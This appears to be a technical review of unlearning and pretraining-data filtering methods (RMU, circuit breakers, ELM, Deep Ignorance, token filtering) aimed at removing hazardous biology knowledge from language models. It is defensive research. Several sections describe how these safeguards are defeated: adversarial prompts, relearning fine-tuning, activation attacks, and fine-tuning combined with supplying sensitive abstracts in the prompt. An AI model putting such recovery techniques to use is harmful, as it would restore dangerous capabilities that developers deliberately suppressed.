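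The constant *c* makes the target vector long, and α sets the weight of the retain data. The forget term is smallest when every dangerous passage produces the same vector, *cu*, which contains no information about the passage, so later layers receive an input useless for answering. The retain term keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as scrambling the activations for hazardous text.

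Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget data for biology, rather than the test questions, so a lower score would reflect more than the suppression of particular answers. RMU brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Linear probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half. An automated search for adversarial prompts got the original model to answer two test prompts in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned model.

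These were strong results in 2024, but the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology, which a student might legitimately ask about. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) later showed that a single word from the forget data in an otherwise harmless question can make such a model misbehave. Li and colleagues excluded later fine-tuning from the threats they considered because a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn just before deploying the model, but this reasoning does not apply to models with public weights.

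RMU requires careful tuning of the length of the target vector. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that a random target was neither necessary nor best. Their circuit breaking makes the new activations perpendicular to the old ones. The loss is

*L* = *a* × ReLU(cos(*h*₀(*x*), *h*(*x*))) on forget data + *b* × ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖ on retain data.

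The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU sets negative cosines to zero, so turning the vector past a right angle has no further benefit. The weights *a* and *b* change during training, shifting the emphasis from the forget data alone to an equal split between the two datasets. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the forget data includes harmful answers without the requests that prompted them, so that training targets how the model writes a harmful answer, however a user might obtain it.

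Zou and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a condition with no attack. Circuit breaking reduced compliance from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent in Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the model's score on a conversation test fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. In Mistral 7B, compliance fell from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent. Training Mistral against known attacks reduced compliance only to 31.7 per cent and lowered its conversation score more. These results were impressive by the standards of 2024, but a model can stop giving harmful answers and still have the knowledge behind them. The attacks also changed only the models' inputs or activations, not their weights.

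The circuit-breaking loss can reach zero without removing any information. Suppose training rotates every two-coordinate representation by 90 degrees, from (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (−*x*₂, *x*₁). Each new vector is perpendicular to its original, so the loss is zero, yet both coordinates are still there. The later layers can no longer use them because those layers are fitted to the old arrangement. To make the information usable again, fine-tuning would only have to undo the rotation or adapt the later layers to the new arrangement.

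Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the text the model should produce instead. Their method, ELM (erasure of language memory), uses the model as its own classifier. It compares the model's next-word probabilities after a prefix that presents the text as written by a novice, *n*, with those after a prefix that presents it as written by an expert, *e*. The target probability of the next word *w* after the preceding text *t* is

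*P*target(*w* | *t*) ∝ *P*(*w* | *t*) × (*P*(*w* | *n*, *t*) / *P*(*w* | *e*, *t*))^η,

where η sets the strength of the change. By Bayes' rule, dividing the two probabilities is equivalent to asking how much more the word suggests a novice than an expert. For example, suppose a technical word has a probability of 0.6 normally, 0.8 after the expert prefix and 0.2 after the novice prefix, and that the only alternative is a vague word. With η = 1, the technical word gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the technical word's probability is about 0.09.

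ELM adds up to three losses:

*L* = λ₁*L*erase + λ₂*L*retain + λ₃*L*fluency.

Each loss term is a cross-entropy, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from a target. *L*erase uses the novice-like target on forget data, and *L*retain uses the original model's probabilities on retain data. *L*fluency applies the novice-like target to text generated from that target, so that a small model stays coherent over a whole passage. Training changes small add-on matrices in the early layers. ELM alters activations through these matrices, but its loss contains no target for the activations.

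The table compares Gandikota and colleagues' measurements of RMU and ELM. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, so its score should stay high. Reverse perplexity measures how poorly a second language model predicts the text produced when a user asks about the removed subject.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
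| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, the model for which Li and colleagues developed RMU, RMU and ELM remove about the same amount of dangerous knowledge, but ELM leaves the model writing more natural text. On Llama 3, RMU removes much less than ELM and reduces general ability more. Perplexity is harder to interpret on Llama, where RMU's figure is lower than the original model's, because repetitive nonsense is also easy to predict. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS in 2025, Gandikota and colleagues also report robustness to adversarial prompts. ELM worked on larger models too. Without the fluency term, it cut Qwen2.5 32B's score on WMDP-Bio from 82.7 to 32.7 per cent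 and on MMLU only from 80.8 to 78.8.

### Testing whether facts are hidden or gone

A model that scores near chance on WMDP-Bio may have lost the facts or only stopped expressing them. Fine-tuning can help show which, but not if the fine-tuning data teaches the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning on some of the facts targeted for unlearning and testing the model on others.

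They begin with a definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and call the answer *Y*. Let θ be the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

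Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. They collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into *T* (four fifths) and *V* (one fifth).
2. They unlearn both *T* and *V*.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on *T*.
4. They measure its accuracy on *V*, the held-out facts.

Since *T* contains no clues to *V*, correct answers on *V* must come from information that was still in the weights.

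A simple example shows how relearning one fact can restore others. Suppose a model stores the answer to each yes-or-no question *i* as *f*ᵢ, either +1 or −1, and outputs *sf*ᵢ, where *s* is one weight shared by all the facts. Setting *s* to zero makes every output zero but leaves the answers stored. Fine-tuning on a few facts then raises *s*, because their stored answers are correct, and this also restores the answers to all the other questions. If unlearning had instead set every *f*ᵢ to zero and left *s* alone, fine-tuning would restore only the facts in the fine-tuning data.

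Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with retain data, and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that overlapped. They set each method's strength so that it cost at most 5 per cent of the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. They then calculated

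recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* / accuracy of the original model on *V*,

with both models fine-tuned on *T* first. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Much stronger unlearning did not help. For the years of events, accuracy on the forgotten facts was still high after fine-tuning even when RMU had reduced accuracy on the retained material to 25 per cent.

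If the original model scores 64 per cent on four-option questions, a model that has lost all the tested knowledge and guesses still has a recovery rate of 25/64, or 39 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent is still most of the way from there to full recovery.

The outcome was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of people with randomly generated names, then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same recovery fine-tuning, so the first two methods had largely removed the facts. Knowledge added in fine-tuning may be stored more superficially in the network, making it easier to remove. Several popular tests of unlearning use invented facts taught in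 this way, so they may make a method look more robust than it would be for dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low score on *V* does not prove removal. If the small model had a separate weight *s*ᵢ for each fact, unlearning could hide each one individually, and fine-tuning on *T* would not recover the facts in *V*. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to hide some people's birth years while still giving others'. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but fine-tuning on *T* brought it back to 83 per cent. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it cannot measure the loss of a skill such as programming.

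More recent evidence is consistent with the 2024 result. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) applied three recovery methods to six unlearning algorithms on three models and found that the removed facts were often easy to recover. Questions that required combining several facts sometimes recovered them more easily than direct questions did.

### Why the knowledge comes back

Nobody can point to the weights that store a particular fact in a large language model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied two-layer networks whose knowledge they could read directly. They trained each network to determine whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed group is a clause and represents a concept. After training, the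 clauses are visible in the first layer's weights.

They then removed one clause from each network while preserving the others. One method was gradient ascent, and another was the task vector, which fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. They also used a form of distillation, training a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The table shows the median number of passes through the fine-tuning data, with a limit of 60, before the networks again recognised 80 per cent of the examples of the removed clause.

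| Removal method | Fine-tuned on the removed clause | On all clauses | On other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

Many networks regained the clause without training on any examples of it. This happened because gradient ascent and the task vector had changed the weights only slightly, but enough to stop the network from expressing the clause. The weights that encoded it still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017 (0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular). In the distilled networks, the distance was about 1.

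To check whether the clause had recovered by chance, Kodama and colleagues compared the change that fine-tuning made to each neuron's weights with the change needed to return to the original network. Between 91 and 100 per cent of the movement lay along the line between the erased and original weights. For a clause with four variables, a random direction would average about 42 per cent. Fine-tuning on other clauses thus moves the weights back toward their original values, probably because the clauses share features that unlearning disturbed and that the remaining task still requires.

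These networks are tiny, and their clauses are much simpler than facts about viruses, but they show how a model can recover knowledge from data that does not contain it. The next question is which data has this effect in a language model. Earlier work, including the BLUR benchmark, suggested that the topic matters, since text about wizards brings back forgotten passages of *Harry Potter*. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in that evidence. BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models fine-tuned for one pass through each received different numbers of updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the peak, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For *Harry Potter*, even the meaningless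 filler text "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as related text.

They proposed that sentence form matters more, and tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model learned all of them by fine-tuning and then unlearned ten authors. The target was the authors' full names, requested in questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City…?" One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. Another contained full-name questions about different authors. To measure similarity of form, the team used

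similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

For example, "born in 1948" and "born in 1949" have a similarity of 11/12. The set about the same authors had an average similarity of 0.23 to the target questions, and the set with the same form had an average of 0.45.

The set with the same form consistently restored more of the names with all three unlearning methods tested. After one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, it brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors brought back none, even though those questions often contained the names the model was supposed to have forgotten. This fits measurements inside the model, where questions of the same form produced representations and weight updates much closer to those of the target questions.

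Unlearning had apparently taught the model to fail on sentences of a particular form. Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the forget data into many forms before unlearning, which suppressed this kind of recovery and did less damage to the rest of the model. Shared form may have contributed to Deeb and Roger's result too, since both *T* and *V* were multiple-choice questions. That would not change their conclusion, because practice with a format cannot teach the model a year that is missing from its weights. However, TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning, so the relative importance of form and topic could differ for knowledge from pretraining.

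Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which unlearning moves the representations. They collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B on forget data and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first few dominant components account for most of the variation. They reflect what many texts have in common, while the long tail of minor components carries details of individual examples. For component *k*, with direction *v*ₖ, the share of the unlearning that later fine-tuning reverses is

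recovery = (*h*ᵤ − *h*ᵣ)·*v*ₖ / (*h*ᵤ − *h*₀)·*v*ₖ,

where *h*₀, *h*ᵤ and *h*ᵣ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A value of 1 means complete reversal.

Gradient ascent changed mainly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes. Minor components recovered much less. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern. In a simplified linear analysis, Xiao and colleagues derive

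recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*q*σₖ²*t*),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, *t* is the amount of fine-tuning and *q* is a constant. Consider a dominant component with 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90 per cent of the change to the dominant component, it has reversed only 2.3 per cent of the change to the minor one.

This fits the other findings. Dominant components capture regularities such as a sentence form shared by many examples, so data of the same form could restore those components even if it contained none of the forgotten content. None of the three studies tested this link directly.

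### Methods built to resist relearning

If changes to minor components last longer, unlearning should concentrate on them. Minor component unlearning (MCU), which Xiao and colleagues propose, removes the average activation and the most dominant components from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss. With RMU, for instance, the forget term becomes

‖*P*(*h*(*x*)) − *cu*‖²,

where *P* projects out those directions. They also applied MCU to MLP breaking, a relative of circuit breaking that works on the outputs of the feedforward part of each layer, where language models seem to store many facts. And they combined it with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from each weight update instead of from the loss.

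Their main test, which Deeb and Roger devised, was to fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and measure its performance on the rest. The table gives the results for WMDP-Bio on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
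| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The best combination scores within two points of guessing after relearning and barely lowers the MMLU score. Two years earlier, every method that Deeb and Roger tested had failed this kind of test. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to MLP breaking alone lowers the score after relearning by only 1.3 points, and adding it to CIR lowers it by 3.3. MCU makes a larger difference on the other two sets of facts, reducing the score from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent for cybersecurity and from 39.4 to 30.9 per cent for the years of events.

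Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of components to remove matters. On cybersecurity, removing the dominant components gave 31.6 per cent after relearning, compared with 36.9 for components from the middle of the ranking and 37.6 for random directions. On biology, the figures were 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7, a small gap in the same direction. The method can be sensitive to its settings. On biology, removing too few components gave 36.7 per cent after relearning, worse than not using MCU at all.

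Their own formula gives reason for caution, because it predicts that the minor component in the example above would also be 90 per cent recovered after 100 times as much fine-tuning as the dominant one needed. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that fine-tuning cannot reliably rebuild minor components, because the updates along them differ from one example to the next and average out. But a test with a fixed amount of fine-tuning cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only slower to return.

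Another approach changes the rule for updating the weights. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, start from the fact that the weights of a language model form matrices. Most unlearning uses an optimiser that scales the update to each weight separately and so ignores how the weights in a matrix work together. A gradient matrix *G* can be written as *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient in each. The spectral update keeps the directions and drops the strengths:

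new *W* = *W* − η*UV*ᵀ.

If the gradient is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction, but a spectral update moves them equally far in both. Spectral updates could therefore be another way to change the minor components that ordinary unlearning leaves unchanged, although Choi and colleagues explain their method in terms of the geometry of the network's layers. They approximate the update because the exact calculation is too slow.

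They compared their models with one that had never been trained on the forgotten authors in TOFU. This is the ideal reference, and it is easy to produce because models learn about these authors only in fine-tuning. After spectral RMU, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched the reference's combined score of 0.74 for forgetting, privacy and usefulness. However, it scored higher than the reference for forgetting (0.72 against 0.64) and lower for privacy (0.85 against 1.00).

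In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) train a model to be uncertain about each word of the forget data, until that uncertainty reaches a set limit. On TOFU, their method scores at least 0.80 on a measure that combines usefulness with failure to reproduce the forgotten answers. A model never trained on the smallest set of authors scores only 0.655, because it can still guess parts of an answer from the wording of the question. The higher score is not a sign of better removal, since an unlearned model that reproduces less of the answers than a model that never learned them is suppressing something. The scores were also measured before any further fine-tuning.

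Choi and colleagues did test relearning. They fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the forgotten material, then measured how much of an answer it needed before it could complete the rest. With every unlearning loss, spectral updates led to less recovery than the usual optimiser. After the same fine-tuning, the model unlearned using NPO with spectral updates stayed close to one that had never seen the material. But the test was small and used invented facts learned in fine-tuning, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove. On WMDP-Bio, spectral updates improved RMU only slightly, from 30.8 to 30.3 per cent, measured before any relearning.

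*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the same kind of reference for its method, DareU. The DareU model regained the forgotten TOFU answers more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model retrained without those answers.

For biology, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combined NPO with training meant to make later fine-tuning less effective. With plain NPO, fine-tuning Zephyr 7B on a few dozen samples of the forget data raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio from about 26 to 63 per cent, roughly the original model's level. With the added training, accuracy after the same fine-tuning was 36 per cent. The added training improved tamper resistance, but fine-tuning on so few samples is a weak test, and accuracy still reached 11 points above guessing.

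A small rise after fine-tuning can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of four models and found that those that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing, since they had nothing to regain. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had wrecked recovered at most 1.2 percentage points because they stayed broken. Of the 16 versions that recovered more than 5 points, 14 were working models that unlearning had changed substantially. Low recovery is therefore evidence of successful unlearning only if accuracy on the forgotten material had first fallen to chance and the rest of the model still works. The best combination from Xiao and colleagues meets both conditions, but its biology results lack the reference that TOFU provides, a model that never learned the material. Producing one requires repeating pretraining on filtered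 data.

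## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that pretraining has already spread through a model's weights. Data filtering removes the documents that contain this knowledge before the model trains on them. The two-weight network suggests that the effect of filtering should last longer, since the network that had never learned about chest tubes took about nine times as long as the edited one to start relying on them.

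Testing this on a language model is expensive because it requires training at least two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and published the models so that others could study them.

### A keyword list and a classifier

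The pretraining data contained about 410 million web documents, too many to check one by one with a large language model. The team therefore started with a keyword list, which an ordinary processor can apply cheaply:

1. The language model Llama 3.3 70B went through 15,231 research papers on sensitive biology and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The papers came from the collection that Li and colleagues had used as forget data for RMU.
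2. The same model then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. The team kept a term only if the sensitive papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in a set of labelled biology papers. This left 6,178 terms.
4. The filter flagged every document that contained two or more of them.

The list of terms flagged 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, many of which must have been harmless. It includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary biology. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list caught 98 per cent of the sensitive documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were sensitive.

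A second step can keep some of the harmless documents that were flagged. ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, estimates the probability that each flagged document is sensitive. The team trained it on 198,184 examples. Some were research papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, since sensitive facts can appear in any of these forms. The team set a very cautious threshold, removing a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the two steps together removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents.

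Building this filter and running both steps on all the data took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training one model. About half of that went on generating text to train the classifier. Training one model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the project's pretraining runs together cost $476,000.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The first 500 billion came from the web. The last 50 billion were used in a final stage called annealing, in which half the text was academic or instructional. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice to replace those removed. The models were otherwise trained in the same way, so a large difference between them is probably due to the filter.

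The strictest version used the keyword list alone in both stages and removed 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. Another version used the list alone on the web data but added the classifier for annealing, which reduced that share to 4.96 per cent.

### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

A model that knows none of the answers on WMDP-Bio can still score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing by using patterns in the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They also showed three other language models the four answers without the question. These models chose correctly 50 to 55 per cent of the time, and all three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly.

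The team dropped those 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They also built a second test, in a format known as cloze, that shows the model each question without the answer options. The answer to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token counts as its choice. Questions with answers such as "all of the above" don't work in this format, so the cloze test has 1,076 questions.

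The table shows the results in per cent. The last column is the average score on MMLU and three other tests, which cover physical common sense, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, robust set | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
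| Keyword list, plus classifier in annealing | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the cloze test, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. Filtering lowers MMLU scores by at most two points. The higher general averages in the last two rows are probably not a benefit of filtering, because most of the gain comes from the last-word test, which is volatile. Scores on that test also rose by eight to ten points when the team trained its models further on multiple-choice questions.

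The filtered models still score about ten points above chance on the robust set. They may have learned some of the answers from documents the filter missed, worked some out from ordinary biology, or used hints that the three other models did not detect. Extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised the score by about two points with or without the filter, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

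These scores also show how a model that has read very little of the material performs on WMDP-Bio, a comparison that tests of unlearning had lacked. On the full set of questions, the strictly filtered model scored 39.9 per cent and the unfiltered one 52.8. Xiao and colleagues' best unlearned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.8 per cent. The two models are too different for an exact comparison, but a model that only lacked the knowledge would normally score higher than that, because it could still use hints in the answers. Unlearning had therefore probably disrupted how the model handled biology questions in general. Circuit breaking had a similar effect in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. It lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, but filtering lowered scores slightly more on the cloze test.

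However, even the unfiltered model did not have much dangerous knowledge. The team stopped training once it scored about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 64.6 per cent on the robust set and 46.3 per cent on the cloze test. A more capable model might also infer more of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

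### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the sensitive papers for two passes, totaling 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The longest comparable attack in the earlier studies they surveyed lasted 3,000 steps, and most were far shorter because the safeguards failed so soon.

Unlike in Deeb and Roger's test, the fine-tuning data covers the same material as the questions. A rise in the score can therefore come from new learning, and the test measures how hard it is to teach a model the knowledge that was filtered out.

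All the models' scores rose, but the filtered models still finished clearly below the unfiltered model. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a little fine-tuning. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below the baseline after tampering. It adds that nobody should expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

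The methods differed even more when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text instead of the sensitive papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the new text was not about biological threats. Removed clauses had come back in the same way in Kodama and colleagues' small networks. The filtered models' scores did not change, presumably because these models had no earlier state containing the knowledge to return to.

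Each 10,000-step run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think a lack of good training data is more likely to stop an attacker than a lack of computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. But they also say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

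### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of what a model learns in pretraining, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a sensitive paper. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. An AI system that can search the web could find such text itself, though a person with the same search tool usually could too.

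Circuit breaking helps here because it interferes with how the model processes text about the subject, wherever the facts come from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt. Adding it to a filtered model combined the two kinds of protection. The combined models also resisted prompts that began with 16 worked examples, and attacks that altered the model's activations directly, better than models with filtering alone.

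Fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and filtering does not stop a model from using text in its prompt, so a model with both defences is still vulnerable to an attacker who combines the two methods. When the team fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combined ones.

A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use text supplied to it. The company could run one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a specialist database only for approved researchers.

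In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with errors that were either subtle or severe enough to make the text nonsense, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but raised the models' scores on most other measures. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-related text, even when false, made the models better at exploiting hints in the answers.

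### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A keyword list that removes one document in twelve also discards a lot of useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Only about 23 per cent of the documents in their data had no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical.

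They compared two ways of filtering a token. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and drove home", in which a classifier has marked "inserted the catheter" as medical. With masking, the model reads the whole sentence but never has to learn to predict the marked words. Training minimises

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With removal, *m*ₜ is the same, but a neutral placeholder also replaces each medical token in the text that the model reads. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, which helps the model predict "and drove home". But the model still sees the word "catheter" and can learn something about it from what follows. Removal prevents this at the price of a gap in the sentence.

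Labelling tokens by hand would take too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens as medical if they activated any of these features, even weakly, so that the label could cover a whole phrase. They then used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on all the pretraining data.

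Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million weights, removing between 3 and 50 per cent of the text. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training instead of at the start.

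### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The study's most striking figure concerns models of 1.8 billion weights, the largest it trained. Removing medical tokens slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. To get these figures, Rathi and Radford measured how badly a filtered model predicts medical text, which is its loss on that text. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

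slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

The ratio looks large partly because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.1, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss 2.4 times as high (7,000 to the power 0.1), and a slowdown of 30 to a loss 1.4 times as high. Both slowdowns grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But they apply to the model at the end of pretraining and do not measure how much medicine the model would learn from fine-tuning.

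Loss on medical text also favours masking somewhat, since masking directly stops a model from learning to predict that text. The researchers therefore also asked their largest models questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities hardly changed, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Token filtering also reduced the correctness of free answers to common health questions by a factor of 10 to 20, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C.

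### How much fine-tuning undoes the filter

The differences were much smaller in fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models, and an unfiltered one that had gone through RMU, on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline did. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the masked one 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal 13 times as many. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss, about three times that of the token-removal model, but most of that gap disappeared within a few steps.

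So in this test, document filtering was only slightly harder to undo than RMU, whereas *Deep Ignorance* had found it more than ten times as hard to undo as earlier methods. An independent experiment makes the gap between these findings look even larger. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on the same kind of data, again with medicine as the subject to remove. Their largest model had about a billion weights and was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens. To catch up with the unfiltered model, it needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers (roughly the length of a novel) after document filtering, and 230,000 after token removal.

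The most likely explanation for the gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens is that the experiments measured different things. Loss on medical papers averages over every word, and many words depend more on the papers' vocabulary and style than on any particular fact. A model can learn the vocabulary and style long before it learns which drug treats which disease. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of specific facts, which a model can learn only by coming across each one or something close to it. The difference in model size may also contribute, as the *Deep Ignorance* models had nearly seven times as many weights. Question answering is the more relevant test of how dangerous a published model is.

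Glarou and Jaggi also find that filtering tokens works better than filtering documents, but by a smaller margin. In their largest model, token filtering took about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's. The advantage grew with model size in both studies. In Glarou and Jaggi's, heavier filtering could explain part of that growth, since they removed 20 per cent of tokens from the largest model's data and 15 per cent from the others'.

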